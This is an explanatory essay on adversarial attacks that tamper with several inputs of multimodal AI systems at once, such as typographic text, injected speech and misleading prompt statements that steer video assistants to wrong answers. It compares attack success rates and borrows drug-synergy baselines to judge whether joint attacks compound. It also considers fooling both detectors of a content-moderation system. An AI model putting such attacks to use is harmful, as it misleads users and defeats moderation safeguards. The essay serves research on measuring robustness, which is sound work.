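# Synergistic and redundant vulnerability when several inputs of a machine learning system are attacked at once

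## Attacking one input or several

Many machine learning systems combine several inputs into a single output. For example, an assistant that answers questions about a video uses the frames, the soundtrack and a typed question. A self-driving car may combine camera images with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong output. Systems with several inputs raise the further question of what happens when someone tampers with two of them at the same time.

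An input channel is a route by which data enters a system. Two channels can share a modality (a type of data, such as text or audio), as two cameras on one car do. A joint attack manipulates two or more channels of the same example.

### What an attacker can change in a video assistant

In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) attacked eight models of this kind. For each question, they picked a wrong answer at random and presented it to the model through one channel. They overlaid text on the frames, mixed a synthetic voice into the soundtrack, or added a misleading statement to the text prompt. The attack succeeded only if the model gave that wrong answer.

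The table shows the percentage of cases in which this happened for four of the models on WorldSense, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions draw on both sight and sound. The "no attack" column shows how often the model chose the attacker's answer without being attacked.

| Model | No attack | Speech | On-screen text | Text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.67 | 60.57 | 73.22 | 76.90 |
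| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-preview | 14.58 | 48.33 | 49.82 | 36.64 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.53 | 43.41 | 56.72 | 53.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.03 | 32.18 | 41.01 | 46.56 |

The most dangerous channel to attack depends on the model and the task. On MMA-Bench, where the model must name an object from 49 labels, injected speech steered Gemini 3.7 Flash to the attacker's label on only 0.76% of the visual questions. Attacking one channel can also reduce accuracy on questions about another. Adding speech lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on the same visual questions from 76.68% to 63.83%, although every frame was intact.

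The three channels also differ in the access an attacker needs. Someone who uploads a doctored video controls both its frames and its soundtrack, but not the question a user later types. This attacker can therefore easily attack picture and sound together, but may be unable to attack picture and prompt together.

### Perturbations, budgets and success rates

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input channel to produce a wrong output, or a particular output of the attacker's choosing. Many researchers use the term more narrowly. For example, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, require that a person cannot tell the altered recording from the original. In their notation, the attacker adds a signal σ, of size at most ε, to a recording x so that the model's output f(x + σ) differs from f(x).

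That limit is called the perturbation budget. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the soundtrack given to audio-video models, where no point of the waveform may change by more than ε. The spoken sentences that Chen and Ghadiyaram used have no such budget, and viewers may well hear them.

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, represent an attack on several channels as a set of perturbations δ₁, …, δₙ, one per channel, each with its own limit, or budget, εᵢ. A change in pixel brightness and a replaced word have no common unit, so an attacker who moves from one channel to two gains freedom that is hard to express as "twice the budget". Comparisons of joint and single-channel attacks usually let the joint attacker use both budgets in full.

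Corruption is damage that no adversary has optimised, such as microphone noise or missing words. Some studies, such as *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization* (2022), evaluate the same defence against both random corruption and adversarial attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, excludes failures that don't involve an adversary. Separating the two is sensible because an attacker searches for the worst change that the budget allows, so a model may handle one well and the other badly.

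The attack success rate is the share of attacked examples on which the attacker reaches the stated goal. A joint attack in one study can rarely be compared directly with a single-channel attack in another, because studies define the goal differently and divide by different totals. Chen and Ghadiyaram count the answers that match the attacker's target and divide by all answers. Hussain and colleagues count any wrong answer (an untargeted attack), but only on questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. An attack makes 30 of those 60 answers wrong, and 20 of those 30 match the target. It also changes 5 of the answers that were already wrong to the target. The untargeted rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%, while the targeted rate is 25 out of 100, or 25%.

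### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the adversary has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. Hussain and colleagues use white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the adversary can only submit inputs and observe outputs, as with most commercial services. Chen and Ghadiyaram assume only black-box access. In a grey-box attack, the adversary knows part of the system. For example, they may know an open-source vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, but not the proprietary language model that processes those numbers.

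Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterise in full, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, while 9 mix several levels. Grey-box access deserves more attention than this count suggests when two channels are attacked, because the attacker may know more about one channel than the other. For example, an attacker might be able to optimise the image perturbation precisely but have to guess at the audio one. If the audio perturbation then adds little, the cause may be the attacker's limited knowledge rather than the model. White-box results are better evidence of the worst case, though few real attackers have that access.

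### Where the channels meet

Fusion is the step at which a model combines information from its channels. In early fusion, the model joins the input features of all channels and feeds them into one network. In middle fusion, each channel has its own network, and these networks exchange information about the features they extract. In late fusion, each channel's network makes its own prediction, and the system combines the predictions, for example by averaging them. Current video assistants mostly resemble middle fusion, with an encoder for each modality and a shared language model that processes the combined features.

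Where a model fuses its inputs plausibly affects how far an attack on one of them can spread. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) gives an intuitive explanation: early fusion lets the attacked input influence how the model extracts features from the clean ones, while late fusion mostly shields them. *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (2020) reports results that fit this explanation, with robustness increasing the later the fusion, at equal attack strength. In contrast, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) finds that early fusion is typically more robust than late fusion in detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, although the difference is nearly negligible for most of the attacks.

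### Why two attacks might compound

An attacker who controls two channels can leave one of them alone, so every single-channel attack is also available to the joint attacker. The best possible joint attack on a given example, with the same goal and the same budget per channel, is therefore at least as strong as the best single-channel attack. This guarantee does not establish how much stronger, if at all, the joint attack will be. It also fails when someone prepares two attacks separately and then applies both, because the two changes can work against each other.

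The other argument, which has some evidence behind it, is that a clean input can help correct for an attacked one. When an attacker alters the camera image, a detector may still find the car in the LiDAR data. The 2020 camera-LiDAR study found that fusion models withstood attacks on one channel considerably better than models that had only that channel, evidently because the clean input helped. An attacker who spoils the clean input as well removes that help, so on this view the second attack matters more than its effect in isolation would suggest.

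The argument depends on the model using the clean channel to correct the attacked one. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (2020) casts doubt on whether this is generally true. Its fusion models predicted better than models with one input but were not necessarily more robust to adversarial attacks. If the clean channel offers little protection, an attacker gains little by attacking it too.

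### Why a second attack might add nothing

Attacks on several inputs may also be redundant. If a measure counts only right and wrong answers, a second attack adds nothing once the first has made the assistant's answer wrong, so a strong attack leaves little room for another to raise the success rate. The text-prompt attack on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B already succeeds on 76.90% of WorldSense questions, so attacking a second channel could add at most about 23 percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the same calculation leaves 53 points. Hussain and colleagues come close to the maximum by attacking sound alone, flipping up to 96% of previously correct answers on one benchmark.

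The gain shrinks further when the attacks succeed on the same questions. Some questions are hard for the model, and almost any attack on them will succeed. In the table, speech succeeds on 60.57% of questions for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and on-screen text on 73.22%. These shares add up to nearly 134%, so each attack must succeed on its own on at least a third of the questions (sometimes by chance, given the "no attack" column). The second attack is unnecessary on those questions. The true overlap may be much larger, but it can't be calculated from success rates alone.

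Hussain and colleagues chose an audio-only attacker because, they argue, coordinating an attack across several channels is technically challenging and easy to detect. Their experiments manipulate only sound, so they don't test this claim. The argument also seems weaker for an attacker who edits a whole video file before uploading it, since changing both picture and sound then takes little coordination.

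Both intuitions can be right, depending on how the system uses its inputs. If a system answers correctly as long as one of its two channels is clean, it fails only when both are attacked. If it needs both channels, attacking either one is enough, and a second attack adds nothing. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, depending partly on the data. When a video shows a dog and the soundtrack carries its barking, either channel may be enough to name the animal, so the information is redundant. *OmniReasoning* (2026), by contrast, introduces a benchmark whose questions require complementary evidence from sound and picture. The terms are easy to confuse, because redundant information favours attacks that compound, while attacks tend to be redundant where each input is indispensable.

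### More ways in, or more damage

Surveys of the field tend to suggest that vulnerabilities compound across inputs. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for practitioners, states that multimodal models inherit the vulnerabilities of all their modalities and that "the adversarial threat amplifies". It supports this with a wide catalogue of attacks, including a matrix that shows which modality the attacker manipulates and which modality is affected. The matrix is useful for seeing where attacks exist, such as when an altered image changes a text output, but it does not compare the damage from manipulating two channels with the damage from manipulating one.

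Jain and colleagues likewise report "new and amplified vulnerabilities", and they discuss the causes in more detail. They describe several cross-modal weaknesses, including failures of integration, where inputs that look harmless separately produce a wrong interpretation after fusion. Attackers can also exploit the shared space in which a model represents images, sounds and words by crafting an image whose representation is close to that of an unrelated text. Other weaknesses they describe occur when a model relies too heavily on one modality, or when one modality is much easier to attack than the rest.

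Poor integration of inputs favours an attacker who can spread an attack over two of them, but when a model relies heavily on one modality, an attacker who already controls it probably has little reason to attack another. The survey cites a 2024 study by Ying and colleagues in which coordinated changes to image and text outperformed changes to either alone. This shows that attacking the second input added something, but not that the two attacks reinforced each other. The evidence is also mostly about images and video, which 58 of the 65 works involve, while only 9 involve audio.

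Much of the discussion of amplification becomes clearer when two claims are separated. The first is that more channels give an attacker more ways in. *Attacks on Multimodal Models* (Iablochnikov and Rogachev, 2024) states that additional modalities increase the range and variety of possible attacks. This claim is well supported. A defender who secures the text prompt of Gemini 3.7 Flash still faces a 56.72% attack success rate through on-screen text, and an attacker can choose whichever channel works best.

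However, an input channel gives an attacker a way in only if the model can use what arrives there. PandaGPT, an older model in Chen and Ghadiyaram's tests, chose the attacker's answer on WorldSense 25.27% of the time without an attack and 25.75% with injected speech. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute the small difference to poor speech recognition, not robustness.

The other claim is that attacking all the channels at once does more damage than one would expect from the separate attacks. Evidence that an attacker has more ways in does not establish this. Every figure in the table above comes from an attack on one channel, and such figures cannot determine the combined effect of two attacks on the same example, which depends on the model, the data and how the attacker prepared the two changes. The question is when attacking a second channel multiplies the damage, and when it adds little or even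 interferes with the first attack.

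## How to measure whether two attacks compound

To find out whether two attacks compound, researchers have to measure the same system under four conditions: with no attack, with attack A only, with attack B only, and with both. Statisticians call this a 2×2 design, because each of the two attacks is either absent or present. Let c be the error rate on clean inputs, a and b the error rates under each attack alone, and j the error rate under the joint attack. The interaction term is then

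j − a − b + c

The interaction between attacks A and B is the error B adds when A is already present (j − a) minus the error B adds to clean inputs (b − c). Suppose a system's error rate is 5% without an attack (c), 30% under A alone (a), 50% under B alone (b) and 60% under both (j). This section uses the same numbers throughout. B adds 45 percentage points to the error rate on clean inputs but only 30 once A is present, so the interaction is −15 points.

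A claim of synergy or redundancy needs a baseline, meaning the joint effect one would expect if the attacks neither helped nor hindered each other. The interaction term uses addition of error rates as its baseline, which is only one option, so it does not by itself establish that the attacks are partly redundant. Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026), in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions*, use the same term to test whether generative models can predict the joint effects of genetic changes, but they use a different baseline for drugs. They stress that whether two factors interact at all depends on the scale of measurement.

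### Baselines from pharmacology

Pharmacologists and toxicologists have worked on this problem for more than a century because they need to know whether two drugs or two poisons do more together than separately, but they have not agreed on how to measure this. Wooten, Meyer and colleagues (2021) recount in *MuSyC is a consensus framework that unifies multi-drug synergy metrics* that a committee met in Saariselkä, Finland, in 1992 to reconcile the two leading definitions of synergy. The committee failed, and recommended only that every study state how it calculated synergy.

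Their methods carry over to attacks fairly directly. The perturbation budget replaces the dose, and the share of examples the system gets wrong replaces the share of cells that die. The table shows four of their baselines applied to the constructed example. The odds of an error rate p are p/(1 − p).

| Baseline | Expected joint error rate | Value | Verdict on the measured 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest single | max(a, b) | 50% | synergy |
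| Additive | a + b − c | 75% | redundancy |
| Independence (Bliss) | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)/(1 − c) | 63% | redundancy |
| Log-odds | odds(a) × odds(b)/odds(c), converted back to a rate | 89% | redundancy |

The strongest-single baseline shows whether it is worth attacking the second channel at all. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, call it "highest single agent". They warn that beating it shows the combination is better than either drug alone, but is very limited evidence of synergy. In the example, the second attack gains 10 points over B alone, which may matter to an attacker but is less than two independent attacks would have gained.

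The additive baseline starts with the clean error rate of 5% and adds 25 points for A and 45 for B. This method can give error rates above 100%, which are impossible.

The independence baseline avoids this. Chester Bliss proposed in 1939 that, if two poisons act independently, the share of organisms that survive both is the product of the shares that survive each. The system in the example answers 95 of 100 clean examples correctly. A leaves 70 of them correct, or 73.7%, and B leaves 50, or 52.6%. If the attacks are independent, 38.8% of the 95 (73.7% × 52.6%), or about 37 examples, survive both, so the joint error rate is 63%. The textbook formula, a + b − ab, has no term for the clean error rate and would give 65%, because it counts the clean errors once for each attack.

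A researcher who fits a logistic regression and tests its interaction coefficient adopts the log-odds baseline, perhaps without noticing. Attack A raises the odds of an error from 1:19 to 3:7, a factor of about 8.1. If A multiplies the odds by the same factor on inputs that B has already attacked, where the odds are 1:1, the joint error rate is 89%. This baseline is hard to exceed when errors on clean inputs are rare, because even a weak attack then multiplies the odds several times.

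The last three baselines all set the interaction term to zero, but on different scales: the error rate, the logarithm of the share of correct answers, and the log odds. Gijsen and colleagues point this out for Bliss independence, which is additive in the logarithm of the surviving share.

The name of a baseline isn't enough to identify its formula. *A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism* (2026), a study of two plant extracts, reports "Bliss" scores but calculates the expected effect as the sum of the two effects minus the control, which is the additive baseline. In the constructed example, a joint error rate of 70% would be synergy under Bliss's formula but redundancy under the additive one. A study of attacks should therefore print its formula and all four error rates, so that readers can apply a different baseline.

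Independence is a reasonable default for error rates, because it needs only the four measurements and its prediction never exceeds 100%. Wooten and colleagues object that it is biased towards antagonism (the pharmacologists' word for a joint effect below the baseline) when both drugs are moderately effective. They attribute this partly to the fact that Bliss's formula concerns the share of cells affected, while laboratories often measure something else, such as growth relative to untreated cells. The objection is weaker for error rates, because an error rate is a share of examples affected. It is stronger when researchers apply the formula to the drop in a detector's average precision or an agent's reward, because such scores combine many partial failures.

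### Comparing budgets instead of effects

All four baselines in the table compare effects. Siegfried Walter Loewe took a different route in the 1920s and compared doses. Suppose a joint attack reaches some error rate with budget ε_A in one channel and ε_B in the other. Let E_A be the budget that attack A would need to reach the same error rate alone, and E_B the corresponding budget for B. Loewe additivity then holds if

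ε_A/E_A + ε_B/E_B = 1

A sum below 1 means the joint attack needs less budget than expected, which is synergy, and a sum above 1 means it needs more. Loewe additivity predicts that all pairs of budgets that produce the same error rate fall on a straight line between the two single-channel budgets on a plot. Pharmacologists call this line an isobole.

Suppose the joint attack in the example reaches 60% with 4 units of image budget and 3 units of audio budget. Alone, the image attack would need 10 units to reach 60% and the audio attack would need 6. The sum 4/10 + 3/6 = 0.9 is below 1, which indicates slight synergy, although the same attack is redundant by the independence baseline. Both results can hold because each attack has diminishing returns. An attacker who wants to get from 50% to 60% does better to add a second channel than to use more budget on the first, but the second channel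 still adds less than it would if the attacks were independent.

Loewe's approach is attractive for attacks on different modalities because each ratio divides one budget by another from the same channel, which cancels the units.

It also has drawbacks. It requires a curve of error rate against budget for each channel, and some attacks, such as an injected spoken sentence, may have no graded budget. The sum is undefined if one attack cannot reach the error rate in question at any budget. The sum also depends on how one measures the budget. If the researchers in the example had measured signal energy, which grows with the square of amplitude, both ratios would be squared and the sum would fall from 0.9 to 0.41. *Mathematical Properties of Incremental Effect Additivity and Other Synergy Theories* (Hanin, Xie and Sachs, 2021) avoids this problem because dose in radiation biology, unlike a perturbation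 budget, has a fixed physical meaning, the energy absorbed per unit of mass.

### Combining an attack with itself

A standard check on any baseline is to combine an agent with itself. Foucquier and Guedj imagine dividing one drug preparation into two tubes and treating them as different drugs. Since both tubes contain the same substance, a sound method should show no interaction. In their simulated example, a dose of 4 units has an effect of 25% and a dose of 8 units has an effect of 91%. For two doses of 4, the additive baseline is 50% and the independence baseline is about 44%. The actual effect of 91% is far above both, so the drug appears strongly synergistic with itself under either baseline.

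This is called the sham test, and the independence baseline fails it when the curve of effect against dose is too steep or too shallow. Doubling the dose does more than two independent doses would if the curve is steep, and less if it is shallow. Twarog, Connelly and Shelat (2020), in *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations*, simulated drugs combined with themselves and measured how far the results were from independence. The results fell below independence by 10.3% on average for the shallowest curve and exceeded it by 2.8% for the steepest.

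Twarog and colleagues simulated 1,000 screens of drug pairs that were additive by Loewe's definition. The Bliss method classified nearly 40% of the pairs with shallow curves as antagonistic, even though they had set its thresholds using self-combinations. When they set those thresholds using only drugs with shallower curves, it classified more than half of the steepest pairs as synergistic.

Switching to log-odds does not help. *Testing Additivity of Lead and Benzo[a]pyrene-Induced Neurotoxicity in Caenorhabditis elegans Assays* (Anceschi, Huayta and colleagues, 2026) shows that an interaction term in a regression on a transformed scale also falsely indicates an interaction between identical chemicals, unless their effect is linear on that scale. Loewe additivity correctly finds no interaction, by definition, because 4/8 + 4/8 = 1.

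Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024) found from the original papers that Bliss defined independence for poisons with different toxic actions, while Loewe defined additivity for drugs with the same site of action. On this reading, the sham test applies Bliss's baseline to a case he never intended it for. Wooten and colleagues go further and reject the test as a measure of validity. They argue that passing it forces Loewe's method to overestimate synergy for drugs with shallow dose-response curves, whatever the drugs are combined with.

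Attacks on two input channels have features of both cases. A changed image and a changed soundtrack enter the system at different places, which favours independence. But after the model fuses the inputs, both changes may push the same output score towards the same mistake, like two drugs with one target. I don't expect either baseline to be right for every model.

The sham test is still useful as an experiment. Suppose an image attack and an audio attack each break 25% of examples on their own, and together they break 91%. If the image attack alone also breaks 91% when its budget is doubled, the apparent synergy may show only that this model fails abruptly once the total disturbance is large enough. Attacking both inputs lets the attacker use more total budget, but using it all on the image would have had the same effect, if the rules allowed it.

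### Ceilings and floors

Synergy is hard to observe when each attack is already strong. If two attacks each break 80% of examples and the clean error rate is negligible, the independence baseline is a 96% joint success rate, so a joint attack can exceed it by at most 4 points. If each breaks 50%, the baseline is 75% and the maximum margin is 25 points. The additive baseline can exceed 100%, which makes synergy impossible by that measure. It is 116% for the speech and on-screen text attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in the WorldSense results.

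Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) excluded one model from their interaction analysis in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* because of this ceiling. They studied ordinary prompt instructions rather than attacks, combining a required output format, an assigned persona and urgent language, and measured how many of 164 programming problems five models solved. The excluded model, o3-mini, solved 59.8% with none of these instructions, and each of the three raised its score by 20 to 30 points. Adding the three gains to the baseline predicts a score well above 100%.

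Their results for another model show that the sign of an interaction can mislead too. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems without special instructions and 73.2% with a particular combination of all three. The additive prediction was 85.4%, so Jadhav and colleagues report an interaction of −12.2 points and describe it as super-additive degradation. The combination removed the gains that the instructions had brought separately, which left accuracy almost the same as without them. A reader who saw only the interaction term might think that the instructions had done great damage together.

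Floor effects arise when neither attack does much alone, and the choice of baseline then hardly matters. If each attack breaks 1% of examples, the two together should break 2% under the additive baseline and 1.99% under independence. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* makes the same observation about tumour risks of a few in a million. If two attacks with no measurable effect alone break 40% of examples together, they are synergistic under every baseline in the table.

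That verdict correctly describes the damage, but it is little evidence about the mechanism. Without raising the error rate, an attack may move a model's score halfway to the threshold at which its output changes. Two such shifts can add up and cross the threshold. To distinguish this addition from real reinforcement inside the model, researchers would need to measure the model's scores as well as its errors.

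### From averages to individual examples

The four error rates don't show which examples each attack breaks. Researchers who test the same examples under all four conditions can group them by which attacks break them. The table does this for two hypothetical systems, with 100 examples each. Both have the running example's error rates of 5% clean, 30% under A, 50% under B and 60% under both. For simplicity, examples that are wrong without an attack stay wrong under every attack.

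| What happens to the example | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 5 | 5 |
| A alone breaks it, B alone does not, both together do | 0 | 15 |
| B alone breaks it, A alone does not, both together do | 20 | 40 |
| Either attack alone breaks it, and so do both | 25 | 0 |
| Only both together break it | 10 | 0 |
| One attack breaks it, but adding the other rescues it | 0 | 15 |
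| Nothing breaks it | 40 | 25 |
| Wrong under the joint attack | 60 | 60 |

In System 1, B breaks every example that A breaks, and the two attacks together break 10 more that neither breaks alone. System 2 has no examples that only the joint attack breaks. There, A and B break entirely different examples, and combining them fails on 15 that one of them breaks alone (10 for A and 5 for B). Every baseline in the previous table still gives the same result for both systems, because their averages are identical.

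Bliss himself allowed for overlap of this kind. As *Drug Combinations* explains, his general formula includes a correlation r between an individual's susceptibility to one agent and to the other. If the stronger agent affects a share E₁ and the weaker a share E₂, the joint effect is

E₁ + E₂(1 − E₁)(1 − r)

With r = 1, the weaker agent affects only individuals that the stronger one also affects, and the formula gives the strongest-single baseline. With r = 0, it gives the independence baseline. *Modeling combination therapies in patient cohorts and cell cultures* covers the opposite extreme from r = 1, where the individuals most susceptible to one drug are the least susceptible to the other. The joint effect is then the sum of the two effects, capped at 100%. The three baselines describe complete overlap, chance overlap and the least possible overlap between the examples that two non-interacting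 attacks break.

In the example, the separate attacks can account for an error rate of at most 75%, even with no overlap, so a joint error rate above that would mean that the model fails on some examples only when both attacks are applied. A joint error rate below 50% would mean that adding an attack corrects the model's errors on some examples. Anything in between, including the measured 60%, is compatible with either pattern or a mixture of the two. Exceeding the additive baseline is therefore unusually good evidence that two attacks compound, although the baseline is often dismissed as naive.

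Chance overlap is also a poor guess for most datasets, because some examples are fragile and others robust. Suppose half the examples are fragile, and each attack breaks 80% of the fragile half and 20% of the robust half. Each attack alone then produces a 50% error rate, so the independence baseline is 75%. But if the attacks act independently within each half, together they break 96% of the fragile examples and 36% of the robust ones, or 66% overall. This 9-point shortfall from the baseline would count as redundancy even though neither attack affects how the other works. Moderate redundancy should therefore be expected by default.

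Sorting examples into groups is harder when a model samples its answers at random. If an attack succeeds on a question in half of all attempts, the joint attack may fail by chance and make the question look rescued. Repeating each condition several times shows how often examples change groups by chance.

### What an optimal attacker can guarantee

The rescued examples in System 2 can't occur if the joint attack is optimal. A joint attacker can always make the same change as a single-channel attacker and leave the other channel clean, so an optimal joint attack breaks every example that either optimal single-channel attack breaks.

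This bound is stronger than the strongest-single baseline. An optimal attacker on System 2 would reach at least 75%, because A or B alone breaks 70 examples and the system gets another 5 wrong without any attack. The measured 60% is therefore at least 15 points below what an optimal attacker would reach. For System 1 the bound is 50%, and the joint attack exceeds it.

Interference occurs when the joint attack does worse than the better single attack. It means that the joint attack was not optimal or that its parts were fixed beforehand, as in a naive combination. It is not evidence that the model resists joint attacks. Interference may still matter in practice, because an attacker who gets one attempt and no feedback can't find out which channel to leave alone.

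The proof requires that the joint attacker has the same goal, has the full budget in each channel, and can choose a different attack for every example. An attacker who must use one perturbation for all examples can still leave a channel alone, but only for all of them at once. In that case, the joint attack is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the strongest-single baseline.

Researchers can approximate the optimal attacker with little computation by counting an example as broken if A alone, B alone or the combination breaks it. This eliminates rescued examples, which a single attack breaks but the combination does not. It also gives the joint attacker three attempts, so a fair comparison would also give each single-channel attack three.

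### What a claim of synergy needs

The budgets must match, and what counts as a match depends on the claim. Researchers can give the joint attacker both budgets in full if they only want to show that access to a second channel increases the danger. To show that spreading an attack is better than concentrating it, they must compare the joint attack with a single-channel attack that has a larger budget, which requires measurements at several budgets. Foucquier and Guedj cite an old rule from pharmacology that experiments with fewer than three dose levels of any drug are unlikely to demonstrate synergy.

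An attacker who puts a false statement in both the image and the prompt shows it to the model twice. If the joint attack does better, the reason may be the second exposure rather than the second channel. Researchers can test this by comparing the joint attack with one that shows the statement twice in a single channel, as was done in an equal-exposure experiment on mobile agents, which are AI systems that operate a phone. The comparison also needs to match the number of queries or optimisation steps. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge a similar confound in their own work, where prompts that combine more instructions are also longer.

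The success criterion and the denominator must be the same in all four conditions. If A and B target different wrong answers, researchers must also decide in advance which answer the joint attack should produce.

Finally, interactions are hard to estimate because they combine the sampling error of four measurements. If researchers in the running example tested a different set of 100 examples under each condition, the 95% confidence interval around the interaction of −15 points would be about ±17 points, so they could not rule out zero. Using the same 100 examples under every condition would narrow the margin to about ±11 points for System 1 and ±7 for System 2. Establishing the 3-point gap between the measured 60% and the independence baseline would take roughly 1,700 examples per condition if each condition used a different set.

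A test that compares only two conditions can't show whether the combined effect of two attacks differs from the sum of their separate effects. Jadhav and colleagues use McNemar's test, which looks at the problems that a model solves under one condition but not the other. GPT-4o-mini was 3.7 times as likely to solve a problem only under the best single instruction as only under the worst combination (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 9.0). This is evidence that the two conditions differ, although picking the best and the worst after seeing the results exaggerates the difference. It is even weaker evidence of compounding if neither attack has a statistically significant effect alone but the two together do. Foucquier and Guedj note that p-values of 0.051 and 0.049 fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold with practically no difference between them.

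Each additional channel doubles the number of conditions to test. A study of attacks on picture, sound and text prompt needs eight, because a synergy seen when all three are attacked may come entirely from two of them. Researchers who test only the single attacks and the full combination can find that attacks compound, but not which channels are responsible.

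## How fusion and decision margins set the outcome

Suppose a platform uses one detector for a video's picture and another for its soundtrack, and blocks the video if either detector flags it. Someone uploading a forbidden film must fool both detectors, while someone trying to get a rival's harmless video blocked needs to fool only one. Attacks on the picture and soundtrack are therefore synergistic in the first case and redundant in the second, even though the blocking rule is the same.

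The first person faces a system that needs only one intact channel to answer correctly, and the second faces a system that needs both. The table shows the error rates when attack A spoils the first channel in 60% of examples and attack B spoils the second in 50%. Neither system makes errors on clean inputs.

| System | A alone | B alone | Both, chance overlap | Both, greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
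| Either intact channel is enough | 0% | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Both channels are needed | 60% | 50% | 80% | 60% |

In the first system, each attack is harmless alone, so any joint success is synergy. In the second, B adds nothing on examples that A has already broken. The joint error rate of 80% is therefore below the additive baseline of 110%, but it equals the independence baseline. When a system needs both channels, attacks are redundant by the independence baseline only if the same examples tend to be easy to spoil in both channels, as in the last column. This overlap helps the attacker in the first system, where both channels of an example must fail.

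### Redundant information, synergistic attacks

In information theory, redundancy and synergy are properties of the data, and their consequences for an attacker are reversed. Partial information decomposition divides what two inputs reveal about an outcome into four parts. *BioSync* (2026), a study of wearable sensors, defines redundant information as what either input provides alone, and synergistic information as what exists only in their combination. The other two parts are the information unique to each input. *ICYM2I* (2025) uses less confusing terms, calling redundant information "shared" and synergistic information "complementary".

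When the information is synergistic, corrupting one channel is enough to make the output wrong. The standard example is the XOR function, which outputs 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 if they match. Quax, Har-Shemesh and Sloot (2016), in *Quantifying synergistic information using intermediate stochastic variables*, calculate that if both inputs are fair coin flips, each alone provides 0 bits of information about the output, while the two together provide 1 bit, which determines it completely. An attacker who flips one input makes the output wrong every time, but flipping both leaves it correct, because that doesn't change whether the inputs differ. Each single attack therefore has an error rate of 100% and the joint attack 0%, which is the most extreme interference possible. *BioSync* simulates a continuous version in which the class is the sign of the product of a heart signal and a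 brain signal, so reversing both signs also leaves the class unchanged.

Quax and colleagues also report that synergistic variables are more resilient to noise, which seems to contradict the account above. They slightly changed the probability distribution of one input and measured how much the mutual information between inputs and output changed. For purely synergistic outputs, the typical change was about 2%, close to the error of their numerical method and significantly less than for randomly generated outputs.

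However, this perturbation changes how often an input takes each value, not what the model receives in a particular case. If one XOR input is 1 in 60% of cases instead of 50%, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the inputs still determine it completely, so the mutual information remains 1 bit. It remains 1 bit even if an attacker flips that input in every example and makes the output always wrong, because mutual information measures whether the inputs determine the output, not whether the output is correct.

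More recent work on information decomposition is consistent with the attacker's view. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a trade-off between the robustness of redundant information and the efficiency of synergistic information. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) describes information that exists only in the combination of channels as fragile, and suggests that designers of safety-critical systems could discourage models from relying on it. It adds that suppressing synergy does not turn it into redundancy. If neither channel is informative alone, as in XOR, no training method can make one of them sufficient.

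### How margins turn added damage into error rates

Most models add up evidence from their inputs, so they are neither purely "either" nor purely "both" systems. For example, a model might compute the score w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ and answer correctly if the score is positive, which makes the score the decision margin. The attacker may change each number in x₁ by at most ε₁ and each number in x₂ by at most ε₂, limits known as ℓ∞ budgets.

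The worst change to the first channel moves every number by the full ε₁ in whichever direction lowers the score. This costs ε₁ times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε₁‖w₁‖₁. The second channel works the same way, and neither change restricts the other, so the largest joint loss is exactly

ε₁‖w₁‖₁ + ε₂‖w₂‖₁

The first attack, with w₁ = (2, −1) and ε₁ = 0.2, lowers the margin by 0.6. The second, with w₂ = (0.5, 0.9) and ε₂ = 0.5, lowers it by 0.7. Together they lower it by 1.3 for every example.

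The error rates of the separate attacks need not sum to the error rate of the joint attack, because an example fails only when the loss exceeds its margin. The outcome depends on how many examples have margins of each size. The table applies the same two attacks to five hypothetical datasets.

| Margins on clean inputs | A alone | B alone | Both | Additive baseline | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
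| All between 0.8 and 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bell curve, mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 21.2% | 27.4% | 72.6% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| Uniform from 0 to 2 | 30% | 35% | 65% | 65% | 54.5% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 45.1% | 50.3% | 72.7% | 95.5% | 72.7% |
| Half at 0.1, half at 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 75% |

In the first row, neither attack ever works alone, but the two together always work. In the last row, each attack breaks the same fragile half of the examples, so combining them causes no further errors. The model and the attacks are the same in both rows, but a researcher who saw only the error rates could easily attribute the difference to how the model combines its inputs.

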